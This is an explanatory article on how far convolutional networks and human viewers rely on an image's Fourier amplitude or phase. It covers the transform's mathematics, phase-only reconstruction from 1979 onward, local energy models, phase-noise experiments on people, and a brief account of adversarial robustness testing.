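# Amplitude versus phase reliance in neural networks and human vision

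## What amplitude and phase are, and how reliance on them is tested

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own width and direction. A wave's amplitude is its strength, and its phase is where its stripes fall. The amplitudes of all the waves make up the image's amplitude spectrum, also called the magnitude spectrum, and their phases make up its phase spectrum. Together the two spectra determine every pixel, so a program can compute both, alter one, and rebuild the image.

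Researchers can also make a recombined image, which has the amplitude spectrum of one picture, the amplitude donor, and the phase spectrum of another, the phase donor. People mostly recognise the phase donor, as Oppenheim and Lim observed in signal-processing demonstrations around 1980. Convolutional neural networks, a common kind of image classifier, may behave differently. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (Tan, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) recounts how Chen and colleagues argued that these networks depend more on amplitude, then trained networks on recombined images to correct this, a method called amplitude-phase recombination (APR). If the argument is right, it would help explain why such classifiers fail on noisy or foggy pictures that people recognise easily. How far it is right depends a good deal on what "depend" means, which takes some mathematics to define.

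### The transform and its two parts

Take a square greyscale image of $N \times N$ pixels, with brightness $x(h,w)$ at row $h$ and column $w$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, in the form that Tan and colleagues use, is

$$X(u,v)=\sum_{h,\,w}x(h,w)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,(uh+vw)}{N}\right)$$

where the sum takes in every pixel, with $h$ and $w$ each running from 0 to $N-1$. The inverse sums over the same range of $u$ and $v$ and recovers the pixels exactly:

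$$x(h,w)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,\,v}X(u,v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\pi i\,(uh+vw)}{N}\right)$$

The whole numbers $u$ and $v$ are spatial frequencies. They count how often a wave repeats down and across the image, up to $N/2$; beyond that they stand for negative frequencies, which are the same waves counted in the opposite direction. Since $e^{i\theta}=\cos\theta+i\sin\theta$, each coefficient $X(u,v)$ is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part, and a complex number also has a length and an angle. The length is the amplitude and the angle is the phase:

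$$A(u,v)=\sqrt{\mathrm{Re}[X]^2+\mathrm{Im}[X]^2},\qquad P(u,v)=\mathrm{atan2}(\mathrm{Im}[X],\,\mathrm{Re}[X]),\qquad X=A\,e^{iP}$$

The recombined image with phase donor $x$ and amplitude donor $y$ is the inverse transform of $A_y\,e^{iP_x}$. Textbooks differ over where they put the factor $1/N^2$. In *Image Transforms*, lecture notes from Imperial College London, Stathaki puts it in the forward transform and says that its location is unimportant. Moving it multiplies every amplitude by the same constant and does not change the phases.

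The function atan2 in the phase formula is the four-quadrant arctangent, which uses the signs of the real and imaginary parts separately and so covers the full circle. Many papers, including Tan and colleagues', print the plain version, $\arctan(\mathrm{Im}/\mathrm{Re})$, which produces wrong images if coded literally. The quotient is the same for $1+i$ and $-1-i$, which point in opposite directions, so the plain arctangent returns 45° for both. For $-1-i$ this is off by half a turn, which swaps the wave's light and dark stripes in the rebuilt image.

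Pixels are real numbers, which ties the coefficients together in pairs: $X(-u,-v)$ is the complex conjugate of $X(u,v)$, meaning the same number with the sign of its imaginary part flipped. Lecture notes in the University of Winnipeg's *Digital Image Processing* (2022) spell out the consequence. Amplitude is the same at opposite frequencies, and phase has the opposite sign. Each pair adds up to one real cosine wave,

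$$\frac{2A(u,v)}{N^2}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(uh+vw)}{N}+P(u,v)\right)$$

in which amplitude sets the height and phase slides the wave along. About half of the coefficients are therefore redundant, and an image of $N^2$ pixels comes apart into roughly $N^2/2$ amplitudes and $N^2/2$ phases, so neither spectrum holds more numbers than the other. The symmetry also guarantees that a recombined image has real pixel values, because each donor brings its own half of the pattern intact. An experimenter who replaces phases with random ones, a manipulation called phase scrambling, has to impose the same pairing or the result will have imaginary pixels.

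The zero-frequency coefficient, $X(0,0)$, is the sum of all pixel values, or $N^2$ times the average brightness. According to the Winnipeg notes, it is typically the largest coefficient, sometimes by orders of magnitude. For ordinary non-negative pixel values its phase is always zero, so average brightness belongs entirely to the amplitude spectrum. Tan and colleagues follow the common practice of transforming the red, green and blue channels separately, so a colour image has three such coefficients. A full amplitude swap therefore also transfers the average colour of the image that supplies the amplitudes, and a classifier that sorted pictures by overall tint would look "amplitude-reliant" for that reason alone.

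### What amplitude and phase carry

Shifting an image so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge changes its phases but not its amplitude spectrum. A shift of $a$ rows and $b$ columns multiplies each coefficient by $e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/N}$, which has magnitude one. Selesnick derives the one-dimensional rule in *Properties of the DFT*. The phase change grows with frequency, so in a 32-pixel image a one-pixel shift changes the phase of the broadest wave by about 11° and that of the finest wave by 180°. Individual phase values are therefore a poor guide to what an image shows, and a picture of a phase spectrum looks like static. The information lies in how the phases relate to each other. Kundur, in *Magnitude and Phase*, describes phase as determining how the waves line up, and amplitude as the relative presence of each wave.

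Amplitude, for its part, fixes the autocorrelation, which measures how closely an image matches a shifted copy of itself:

$$r(a,b)=\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)\,x(h+a,\,w+b)$$

again with wrap-around. The proof takes two of Selesnick's rules. Convolving two signals multiplies their transforms, and reversing a real signal conjugates its transform. Autocorrelation is the convolution of an image with its own reversed copy, so its transform is $X$ times its conjugate, which is $A^2$. The phases cancel. Any two images with the same amplitude spectrum have the same autocorrelation, however different they look. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, prove the matching statement for whole collections of images whose statistics are the same at every position: the average squared amplitudes determine all correlations between pairs of pixels. Altering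 the phases while preserving that uniformity changes only relations among larger groups of pixels.

Photographs of the world also resemble one another in amplitude. Ricci and colleagues note that amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is spatial frequency, so a wave with stripes half as wide has about half the amplitude. Photographs of quite different things share this slope and differ only in their departures from it. Two natural photographs are therefore more alike in amplitude than in phase, which may account for some of phase's apparent importance when either is swapped between them.

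Edges depend on phase, and the square wave shows why. Its Fourier series is $\sin x+\tfrac13\sin 3x+\tfrac15\sin 5x+\dots$, and at the jump from dark to light every one of those sine waves crosses zero going upwards. They are all in phase there and at the reverse jump, and nowhere else. Kovesi (1999), in *Image Features from Phase Congruency*, built an edge detector on this fact, starting from a measure that Morrone and Owens had defined:

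$$PC(x)=\max_{\bar\phi}\frac{\sum_n A_n\cos(\phi_n(x)-\bar\phi)}{\sum_n A_n}$$

Here $\phi_n(x)$ is the angle that wave $n$ has reached at position $x$, and $\bar\phi$ is the common angle that fits all the waves best. The measure is 1 where the waves all have the same angle and near 0 where their angles are widely spread. Doubling the contrast doubles every $A_n$, so the factor cancels and the measure stays the same. Kovesi also drew a grating in which the amplitudes stay at $1, \tfrac13, \tfrac15$ and so on while the common angle moves from 0 to 90°. The step edge gradually becomes a thin line, with no change in the amplitude spectrum.

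Saying that a person or a network "relies on phase" means that their answers change when the phases do, not that either computes a Fourier transform. Field (1987) wrote in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* that the idea of a global transform in the visual cortex had lost serious support, because the cells respond to small regions and to fairly broad bands of frequency. The filters in a convolutional network are also local.

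### A swap worked by hand

Four samples are enough to show a swap. Let $x=(1,0,0,0)$, a single bright point, and $y=(1,1,0,0)$, a bar two samples wide. The one-dimensional transform gives $(1,1,1,1)$ for $x$ and $(2,\,1-i,\,0,\,1+i)$ for $y$.

| Frequency | Amplitude of x | Phase of x | Amplitude of y | Phase of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 2 | 0° |
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 1.41 | −45° |
| 2 | 1 | 0° | 0 | undefined |
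| 3 | 1 | 0° | 1.41 | 45° |

Frequency 3 is the mirror partner of frequency 1, hence the equal amplitudes and opposite phases. Putting the phase of $x$ on the amplitude of $y$ gives the coefficients $(2,\,1.41,\,0,\,1.41)$, and the inverse transform turns them into

$$\tfrac14\left(2+2\sqrt2\cos\tfrac{\pi n}{2}\right)=(1.21,\;0.50,\;-0.21,\;0.50)$$

for $n=0,1,2,3$. The result has one peak, at sample 0, where $x$ has its point, and it falls away equally on both sides as $x$ does. The flat top that $y$ has across samples 0 and 1 is gone. What the result takes from $y$ is less visible. Its average is 0.5, as for $y$, against 0.25 for $x$. Its autocorrelation is $(2,1,0,1)$, which is exactly $y$'s. By eye one would match it to $x$; by pairwise statistics it is $y$.

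The third sample is negative, which a pixel value cannot be, and the first exceeds 1, the top of the usual range. Every study that uses recombined images has to deal with such values, either by clipping them to the range or by rescaling the whole image to fit. Here both methods give $(1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$, whose amplitudes are $(2,1,0,1)$. The amplitude at frequencies 1 and 3 has dropped from 1.41 to 1, so the image no longer has the amplitude spectrum of its amplitude donor. On real photographs the results differ. Rescaling changes contrast and average brightness but keeps the phases at all nonzero frequencies, while clipping distorts both the amplitude and phase spectra by an amount that varies from image to image.

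Combining the amplitude of $x$ with the phase of $y$ causes a different problem. At frequency 2 the bar has no wave, so there is no phase to copy, but the amplitude taken from $x$ is 1. Most software returns an angle of 0° for a coefficient of zero, which yields $(0.85,\,0.35,\,0.15,\,-0.35)$. An angle of 180° would be just as faithful to $y$, but yields $(0.35,\,0.85,\,-0.35,\,0.15)$. The arbitrary choice of angle therefore moves the peak by one sample. Exact zeros are rare in photographs, but very weak waves are common at high frequencies, and sensor noise or rounding can determine their angles. A phase-only image gives every wave the same amplitude, so these meaningless angles count as much as any others. Kovesi dealt with a related problem in phase congruency, which becomes unstable where all the amplitudes are tiny, by adding a small constant to the denominator.

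### Three kinds of test

Researchers have probed reliance on amplitude and phase in three main ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

A **conflict test** presents a recombined image and records whether the answer matches the amplitude donor's class, the phase donor's class or neither. The share of "neither" answers can be large when there are many classes, and a ratio of the other two shares leaves it out. Ricci and colleagues ran a version of this test on a network that sorts close-up photographs of cotton and lace. They swapped the phases between test images of the two fabrics and compared the network's error on the swapped and original images, which would be equal if the network used only amplitude.

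A **removal test** destroys one component and measures how far accuracy falls. Phase scrambling removes the phase information, and giving every image the same amplitude spectrum removes the information amplitude carries about the class.

In a **training test**, the experimenter trains a network on images in which only one component predicts the label, then measures what the network has learned. Ricci and colleagues did this for phase with two kinds of training set. In one, they set all amplitudes to 1. In the other, they gave the lace images the amplitudes of the cotton images, which also leaves phase as the only difference between the classes but keeps the natural $1/f$ slope.

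These tests can give three different results for one system. Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 points to the class that an image's amplitude indicates and 0.4 points to the class that its phase indicates, then picks the class with the highest total. On recombined images, it always chooses the class of the image that supplied the amplitude, so a conflict test indicates complete reliance on amplitude. If the phase of an ordinary image is scrambled instead, the correct class still has 0.6 points and no rival has any, so accuracy does not fall. Accuracy also stays the same if the amplitude information is removed, because the correct class still has 0.4 points. A removal test therefore indicates that the classifier needs neither. An untrained copy of the classifier, if trained on images where only phase is informative, might learn to classify well from phase, but this would show little about what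 the original classifier relies on.

Removal tests can overstate how much a network relies on amplitude or phase. Scrambled and phase-only images are unlike anything in a normal training set, so accuracy can collapse because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing component mattered little. Training tests avoid this problem because the network gets used to such images, but they measure a different network from the one in question. People can take conflict and removal tests but not training tests, because they already have a lifetime of ordinary visual experience and cannot be retrained from scratch.

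### Networks, image sets and attacks

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. They apply the same small filters at every position in the image and stack many such layers, so that later ones respond to larger regions. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels square, converts each into a list of numbers, and combines information across all the patches through a mechanism called attention. It has less built-in bias toward local patterns, so it makes a useful comparison.

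These tests often use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as "frog" and "truck". ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Their corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, are used to measure robustness to common corruptions, which are degradations not designed to fool a network. Each contains the original test images altered by 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

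The standard score on ImageNet-C is mean corruption error. For each corruption $c$ one adds up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The score is the mean over all 15 corruptions, times 100. Lower is better, and 100 means no better than AlexNet. On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually report the plain average error without dividing by AlexNet's, so figures from the two sets are not comparable.

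Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, are small changes that someone computes in order to make a particular model fail. The attacker has a budget $\epsilon$. Under the commonest rule, written $l_\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, often 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. Another rule, $l_2$, limits the square root of the summed squared changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the budget in a single step. It works out, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the model's loss $\ell$, its measure of error, and moves every pixel that way:

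$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model and $y$ here the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the directions each time, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the budget.

A robustness figure depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with standard training. Its accuracy was 94.8% on clean test images and 80.9% under common corruptions at the highest severity. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 cut accuracy to 65.6%, and 20 steps of PGD with the same budget cut it to 0.0%. They then used FGSM for adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. Accuracy rose to 87.4% against FGSM but was only 3.4% against PGD. The network had learned to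 withstand one particular attack, a failure that specialists call catastrophic overfitting, and the FGSM figure alone would have made it look robust.

AutoAttack is designed largely to prevent such mistakes. It runs four attacks that need no manual tuning, including one that doesn't use gradients, and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

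## 1979 to 1991: images rebuilt from phase alone

Engineers already regarded phase as the more important half of an image's Fourier transform by 1979. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues tried to explain why in *Phase in Speech and Pictures* (1979). They made a phase-only image of a photograph by setting every amplitude to 1, and many of the picture's features survived. The result looked like a noisy, high-pass filtered copy, which keeps fine detail but loses broad areas of light and dark. They also made an amplitude-only image by keeping the amplitudes and setting every phase to zero. It showed a small bright region on a dark background and did not resemble the original. Any photograph would give much the same result, because waves with zero phase all peak at the same point.

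The results were similar for speech. The group transformed a whole recorded sentence, "Line up at the screen door", and set its amplitudes to 1. Every word remained intelligible, though the voice sounded thin and noisy. The amplitude-only version sounded speech-like but had no intelligible words.

Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, swapped the phases of two photographs while keeping each one's amplitudes. Each result most closely resembled the photograph that supplied its phases. Later studies copied this swap, including work from 2026 that makes it inside trained networks. Swapping the phases of two spoken sentences gave the same outcome. Oppenheim and Lim also combined one photograph's phases with the average amplitude spectrum of five unrelated pictures, which looked more natural than the version with flat amplitudes. Amplitude evidently contributes something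 to an image's appearance, but unrelated pictures can supply a good part of it. These findings rest on a handful of examples that Oppenheim and Lim judged by eye and ear. Controlled experiments on human recognition began in 1982.

Crystallographers had seen the effect twenty years earlier. X-ray diffraction records the amplitudes of a crystal's transform but not its phases, so they must find the phases by other means. Oppenheim and Lim recount how Srinivasan, in 1961, kept the correct phases for a crystal of L-tyrosine hydrochloride but replaced the amplitudes in three ways: with a constant that tapered off at high frequencies, with a random shuffle of the true values, and with the amplitudes of a different structure. With the constant, most of the peaks in the rebuilt density map still fell where the atoms were. With the other structure's amplitudes, the map resembled the crystal that had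 supplied the phases.

### Explanations for the dominance of phase

Setting every amplitude to 1 multiplies the transform by $1/A(u,v)$, which engineers call whitening. Amplitude in photographs falls with frequency, so whitening boosts the high frequencies, which sharpens lines and edges. The lines and edges stay in place because a filter that doesn't change phase spreads or sharpens a feature around its original position. On this account, a phase-only image is recognisable because, like a line drawing, it shows lines and edges in their original positions.

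The 1979 paper called this account incomplete, and the 1981 paper repeated the criticism. A true filter is the same for every image, but this one depends on the image's own amplitudes, so the operation is not linear. The factor $1/A$ also has peaks and dips on top of its general rise, and these can erase features. For example, a steady vowel is identified by its resonances, or formants, which appear as peaks in its amplitude spectrum. Whitening flattens these peaks, so the vowel is lost. A more extreme case is a spoken sentence joined to its own time-reversed copy, with a strong click between them to keep the transform positive. Every phase is then zero, so the phase-only version is a single click.

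To explain why the sentence and the vowel differ, the authors proposed that phase-only versions stay intelligible when the amplitude spectrum of the whole signal is "sufficiently smooth". A sentence passes through many different sounds, whose spectra average out over its full length, so whitening it does little harm to any particular sound. A vowel has the same peaks throughout, and whitening flattens them. An appendix to the 1979 paper connects smoothness with a short autocorrelation. The authors offered this as a first step, and speculated about part of the connection rather than proving it.

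The 1981 paper also collected statistical arguments:

- Tescher found that, for random signals, phase needs about two more bits than amplitude to keep the rounding error equal. That means steps four times as fine.
- Pearlman and Gray put the difference at 1.37 bits, using the theory of how much distortion a given number of bits must cause.
- Kermisch analysed holograms that record only phase, and calculated that about 78% of the light in the rebuilt image reproduces the original while 22% degrades it.
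- Srinivasan and Chandrasekaran compared pairs of crystal structures. The correlation between two phase-only versions closely followed the correlation between the true structures, while amplitude-only versions varied over a much narrower range.

Oppenheim and Lim did not consider any of their explanations "general and totally conclusive". The first three arguments concern numerical error or light, not whether anyone can recognise the picture. The fourth is closer to recognition because it concerns whether different things stay different, but it deals with crystals rather than pictures.

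None of these arguments accounts for the similarity of natural amplitude spectra. Hsiao, Ip and Millane (2003), in *Effects of Spectral Amplitude and Phase Errors on Interpretability of Images*, added random errors to the amplitudes or phases of a photograph, rescaled the results to equal energy, and compared images with the same mean-square error. When the errors were large enough to make either component almost random, the images were about equally unrecognisable. This is consistent with the classic swap, they pointed out, because another photograph's amplitudes have a similar overall distribution and so do much less damage than random ones, whereas its phases are far from the originals. They acknowledged that mean-square error is a crude measure for edges, but their result suggests that the swap exaggerates the importance of phase.

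### When phase determines the whole signal

A phase-only image discards the amplitudes, but a computer can sometimes get them back. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase or Magnitude*, worked out when. Their conditions concern the z-transform, which for a signal of $N$ samples is

$$X(z)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,z^{-n}$$

Its zeros are the complex numbers $z$ at which it is zero. On the unit circle, where $z=e^{i\omega}$, it equals the Fourier transform at frequency $\omega$.

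Suppose a real signal of finite length has no zeros on the unit circle and no two zeros that are reciprocals of each other, $z_0$ and $1/z_0$. Then the only other signals of this kind with the same phase spectrum are its positive multiples. Phase can't determine the signal's scale, since doubling a signal doubles its amplitudes but doesn't change its phases. If the signal's $N$ positions are known, its phases at any $N-1$ distinct frequencies between 0 and $\pi$ determine it up to scale.

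A small example shows why the theorem excludes reciprocal zeros. The signal $(0,1,0)$ has the transform $e^{-i\omega}$, and $(1,3,1)$ has the transform $e^{-i\omega}(3+2\cos\omega)$. The factor $3+2\cos\omega$ is always positive, so the two signals have the same phase at every frequency. The zeros of $(1,3,1)$ are reciprocals of each other, and together they produce a symmetric blur that does not change the phase.

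The proof takes two signals, $x$ and $y$, that meet the conditions and have the same phases. Convolving $x$ with a reversed copy of $y$ cancels the phases, so the result is symmetric and its zeros come in reciprocal pairs. These zeros are the zeros of $X$ and the reciprocals of the zeros of $Y$. If $z_0$ is a zero of $X$, then $1/z_0$ must also be among them. The conditions rule out $1/z_0$ as a zero of $X$, so $z_0$ must be a zero of $Y$. By the same reasoning, every zero of $Y$ is a zero of $X$, so the two signals can differ only by a constant factor.

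Recovering a signal from amplitude alone requires stricter conditions than recovering it from phase. If all the zeros of a finite signal lie outside the unit circle, or all lie inside it, amplitude determines the signal except for its sign and a shift in position. Otherwise, moving a zero to its reciprocal can produce a different signal with the same amplitude spectrum. For example, $(6,5,1)$ has zeros at $-1/2$ and $-1/3$. Moving the first to $-2$ gives $(3,7,2)$. Both signals have autocorrelation values of 62, 35 and 6 at shifts of zero, one and two samples, so their amplitude spectra are the same. Hayes and colleagues judged that most finite signals of practical interest meet the conditions for phase and that few meet those for amplitude.

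They also gave a procedure for recovering the signal from the phases of an $M$-point transform, where $M$ is at least $2N$. The signal must be known to start at sample 0 and to be zero beyond its $N$ samples.

1. Combine the known phases with a guessed amplitude spectrum, such as a constant, and invert the transform. The result usually spills over into samples beyond the first $N$.
2. Set those extra samples to zero.
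3. Transform the trimmed signal. Keep its new amplitudes, put back the known phases, and invert.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the signal stops changing.

The total squared error never rises from one round to the next. For an eight-sample signal with $M=16$, the error fell from 12.0 after 10 rounds to 0.07 after 1,000. With $M=128$, it was below 0.001 after 500 rounds. Oppenheim and Lim ran an accelerated version on a 128×128-pixel photograph, starting from the phase-only image. After 50 rounds, they could not tell the result from the original by eye.

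There is also a direct solution. If $\theta(\omega)$ is the phase at frequency $\omega$, then turning the transform back by that angle must leave a real number, so

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,\sin\big(n\omega+\theta(\omega)\big)=0$$

Each frequency gives one such linear equation, and $N-1$ of them determine every sample relative to the first. A 256×256-pixel picture needs about 65,000 equations. Oppenheim and Lim warned that both methods are likely to be sensitive to phase errors.

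### Recoverable is not the same as recognisable

The theorem does little to explain why people recognise phase-only images. An ordinary transform of an image has roughly $N^2/2$ phases, too few to determine its $N^2$ pixels. Those phases can be combined with any set of amplitudes that has the right symmetry, which is why amplitudes can be swapped between images. The theorem's extension to images uses a transform at least twice as large in each direction, as if the picture had a wide black border. The extra phases, together with the knowledge that the border is black, supply the missing information. A recombined image resembles the image that supplied its phases even without the larger transform or the known border.

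In two dimensions, amplitude is mathematically nearly as informative as phase. Hayes's doctoral thesis (1981), also titled *Signal Reconstruction from Phase or Magnitude*, showed that the amplitude spectrum determines almost every finite image, up to its sign, its position and a rotation by 180°. Moving a zero to its reciprocal reverses one factor of a polynomial. A long one-dimensional signal always has several factors, so one can reverse some and leave the rest. Almost no polynomial in two variables can be factored, so one can only reverse the entire image, which rotates it by 180°. Yet an amplitude-only image looks like a bright spot, so an image can be recoverable from its amplitude without being recognisable in it.

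A viewer of a phase-only image, by contrast, sees only the reconstruction procedure's first guess, before any later rounds, and that guess already has its edges in the right places. The first guess from amplitude, with all phases set to zero, has nothing in the right place and is harder to improve. Hayes had a procedure for recovering images from amplitude, but it appeared to work only when the starting estimate was close to the correct image.

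Some signals reverse the usual result. Hayes pointed out that a signal convolved with its own mirror image has zero phase at every frequency. Its amplitude-only version is therefore a perfect copy, while its phase-only version is a single point.

### Textures and small patches

Textures can reverse the result of a swap too. *Amplitude swapping*, a demonstration page for the image-processing package ImagePhaseCongruency, notes that amplitude can determine what the swapped image looks like when a texture's amplitude spectrum is concentrated in a few places. Corduroy, for instance, consists mostly of one wave and its multiples. If a portrait is given corduroy's amplitudes, nearly all the waves that made up the face become too weak to see. The result is stripes with corduroy's width and direction, and the portrait's phases can do little except shift them sideways. The steady vowel is a similar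 case in sound.

Less regular textures fall in between. Galleani, Cohen and colleagues (2002), in *Phase-amplitude study of clouds*, rebuilt cloud images with varying contributions from phase and amplitude, and concluded that both contribute to the cloudlike appearance. The balance may also vary among ordinary pictures. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, cite three studies from the 1990s which imply that it depends on the image's exact phases.

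The most important limit concerns the size of the transformed region. In *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude in patchwise image reconstruction*, Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991) cut natural images into patches, transformed each patch separately, and combined the local phase of one image with the local amplitude of another. (This Hayes is not the author of the reconstruction theorem.) The result looked like the image that supplied the phase when the patches were large, as in earlier work, but like the image that supplied the amplitude when they were small enough.

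The reason is that dividing the picture into patches ties each amplitude to a location. In a whole-image transform, every wave covers the entire picture, so its amplitude doesn't indicate where anything is, and only the alignment of many waves can place an edge. In a patch-by-patch transform, an edge raises the amplitudes of waves running across it in its own patch and leaves a blank patch next door unaffected. Each patch keeps its place after the swap, so the amplitude donor's edges stay roughly where they were. The borrowed phases can move an edge only within its own patch, which means a few pixels if the patches are 8 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image. A one-pixel patch has a single amplitude, which is its brightness, and a phase of zero, so swapping amplitudes at that size swaps the pictures completely.

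Morgan and colleagues called the position of the patches "local sign" and distinguished it from the texture inside them, which amplitude dominates. A patch's average brightness is also part of its amplitude spectrum, so small patches together preserve a low-resolution version of the image that supplied the amplitudes. The researchers reported that this did not fully explain their result. Blurring the images beforehand made amplitude even more dominant, presumably because a small patch of a blurred image contains little fine structure for the local phases to position.

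The 1979 paper had described the same reversal in speech, where phase matters over a whole sentence but matters little over short segments. Speech synthesised from short segments with the correct amplitudes and zero phase is highly intelligible, but with the correct phases and flat amplitudes it is almost unintelligible. The order of the segments in speech, like the layout of the patches in an image, already supplies the rough positions that phase would otherwise carry. A system built from local parts, such as the visual cortex or a convolutional network, could therefore recognise the image that supplied the phase in a whole-image swap even if each part measured mainly local amplitude.

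## 1982 to the 2010s: how far human recognition depends on phase

The early demonstrations did not establish how accurate a picture's phases have to be for people to recognise it. Piotrowski and Campbell examined this question in *A demonstration of the visual importance and flexibility of spatial-frequency amplitude and phase* (1982). *Phase noise and the classification of natural images* (2006), by Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner, recounts that they repeated Oppenheim and Lim's swap and got the same result. Piotrowski and Campbell also rounded every phase to one of a few permitted angles (quantisation). According to Thomson and colleagues, natural images were still recognisable after severe rounding.

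Some trigonometry makes this less surprising. A wave whose phase is wrong by an angle $t$ still matches the original wave in proportion to $\cos t$. If the errors spread evenly between $-\theta$ and $+\theta$, the altered image's correlation with the original is, on average,

$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\theta}\int_{-\theta}^{\theta}\cos t\,dt=\frac{\sin\theta}{\theta}$$

with $\theta$ in radians. Four permitted angles shift no phase by more than 45°, which leaves a correlation of 0.90. Three permitted angles leave 0.83.

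Rounding phases to only two angles creates a new problem because it adds symmetries to the image. If the angles are 90° and −90°, every coefficient is purely imaginary, so rotating the rebuilt image by 180° produces its negative. The rebuilt image therefore contains both the original picture and an equally strong upside-down negative of it. Thomson and colleagues cite evidence that rounding to more than 16 angles has no visible effect.

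### The local energy model

People evidently need the phases to be roughly right but not exact. One model of how vision finds lines and edges would explain both facts. Morrone and Burr (1988), in *Feature Detection In Human-vision*, proposed that people see features where the waves in an image come into phase. The model works in four steps:

1. Filter each small region of the image in two ways. An even-symmetric filter has a central stripe with matching flanks and responds best to a line. An odd-symmetric filter is light on one side and dark on the other, and responds best to an edge.
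2. Square the two outputs, add them and take the square root. The result, called local energy, is never negative.
3. Mark a feature wherever local energy reaches a peak.
4. Compare the two outputs at the peak. If the even filter dominates, the feature is a line, and if the odd filter dominates, it is an edge. If both respond, people see a line and an edge, either together or alternating in time.

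The sign of the stronger output distinguishes light lines from dark lines, and dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark edges.

To see what this has to do with phase, let $A_n$ and $\phi_n(x)$ be each wave's amplitude and angle, as in Kovesi's phase congruency formula. If the filters pass all the waves equally, their outputs and the local energy are

$$e(x)=\sum_n A_n\cos\phi_n(x),\qquad o(x)=\sum_n A_n\sin\phi_n(x),\qquad E(x)=\sqrt{e(x)^2+o(x)^2}$$

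This $E(x)$ equals the top line of Kovesi's formula. If each wave is drawn as an arrow of length $A_n$ pointing in direction $\phi_n$, and the arrows are laid end to end, the local energy $E$ is the straight-line distance from the start of the first arrow to the tip of the last. For three waves with amplitudes 1, 1/3 and 1/5, local energy is 1.53 where their angles agree and 0.74 where the angles are 120° apart. Random phases leave few places where many waves agree, so the peaks that mark lines and edges mostly disappear. Small errors do much less harm, since phase errors of up to 45° in either direction shorten the sum at an edge by only about 10% on average.

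Morrone and Burr tested the model on a series of images and found that it predicted well where people see features. According to *An analysis of local energy and phase congruency models*, an earlier version by Morrone and Owens (1987) included the hypothesis that the points of greatest phase agreement coincide with the features people perceive, even some illusory ones. One such feature is the Mach band, a light or dark line that people see where a gradual change in brightness starts or stops.

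Simple cells in the visual cortex could supply the two outputs. Each responds to stripes at a particular position, and Wichmann and colleagues cite recordings from cats and monkeys in which neighbouring simple cells tended to prefer phases about 90° apart, as even and odd filters do. However, the recordings also found cells with every phase preference, rather than two distinct classes of line and edge detectors.

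### How much phase noise people tolerate

Experiments on simple striped patterns had already suggested that people are not very sensitive to phase. Burr (1980) found that people noticed a shift between the component waves only when it reached about 30°. Badcock argued in the 1980s that people detected even these shifts through the changes they caused in local contrast, and had no direct access to phase.

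Wichmann and colleagues tested whether this holds for photographs. On each trial they showed two pictures side by side for 50 milliseconds, and the viewer pressed a button to say which one contained an animal. Both pictures had the same amount of phase noise, which the researchers made by adding a random angle between $-\theta$ and $+\theta$ to every phase. They used eight values of $\theta$ from 0° to 180°. Thirteen people saw the pictures in black and white and 13 saw them in colour, with 50 trials at each noise level and no picture repeated.

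Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to ±90° of phase noise. At ±120° it was still at least 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the formula above gives a correlation of only 0.41 between the noisy pictures and the originals. At ±180°, where the phases are completely random, people scored just above chance. Colour added two or three percentage points.

To test whether the noise did more than make the animals fainter, Wichmann and colleagues had the same people look for animals in pictures with intact phases and reduced contrast. The participants were guessing at 5% of the original contrast and got more than 75% right when contrast was above 25%. The researchers then matched each noise level to a contrast level and found that people did worse with the noise. They concluded that phase noise damages edges and object boundaries in a way that low contrast does not.

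The gap is probably a little smaller than they reported. They matched the conditions by taking the cosine of the average phase error, which makes ±120° of noise equivalent to 50% contrast. Averaging the cosines of the individual errors instead gives 41%. Phase noise also leaves a picture's total contrast unchanged, so the contrast lost from the animal's outline reappears elsewhere as cloudy clutter. Some of the gap may come from having to find the animal behind this clutter, which the low-contrast pictures didn't have.

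Tolerance varies a lot between pictures. Thomson and colleagues showed two observers three images in succession, for 300 milliseconds each. Two had completely random phases and the third had less noise, and the observers had to pick the odd one out. Across the 15 photographs, the noise range had to be between 10% and about 45% narrower than full randomisation for them to succeed. By the correlation formula, they needed between about 0.11 and 0.57 of the original structure.

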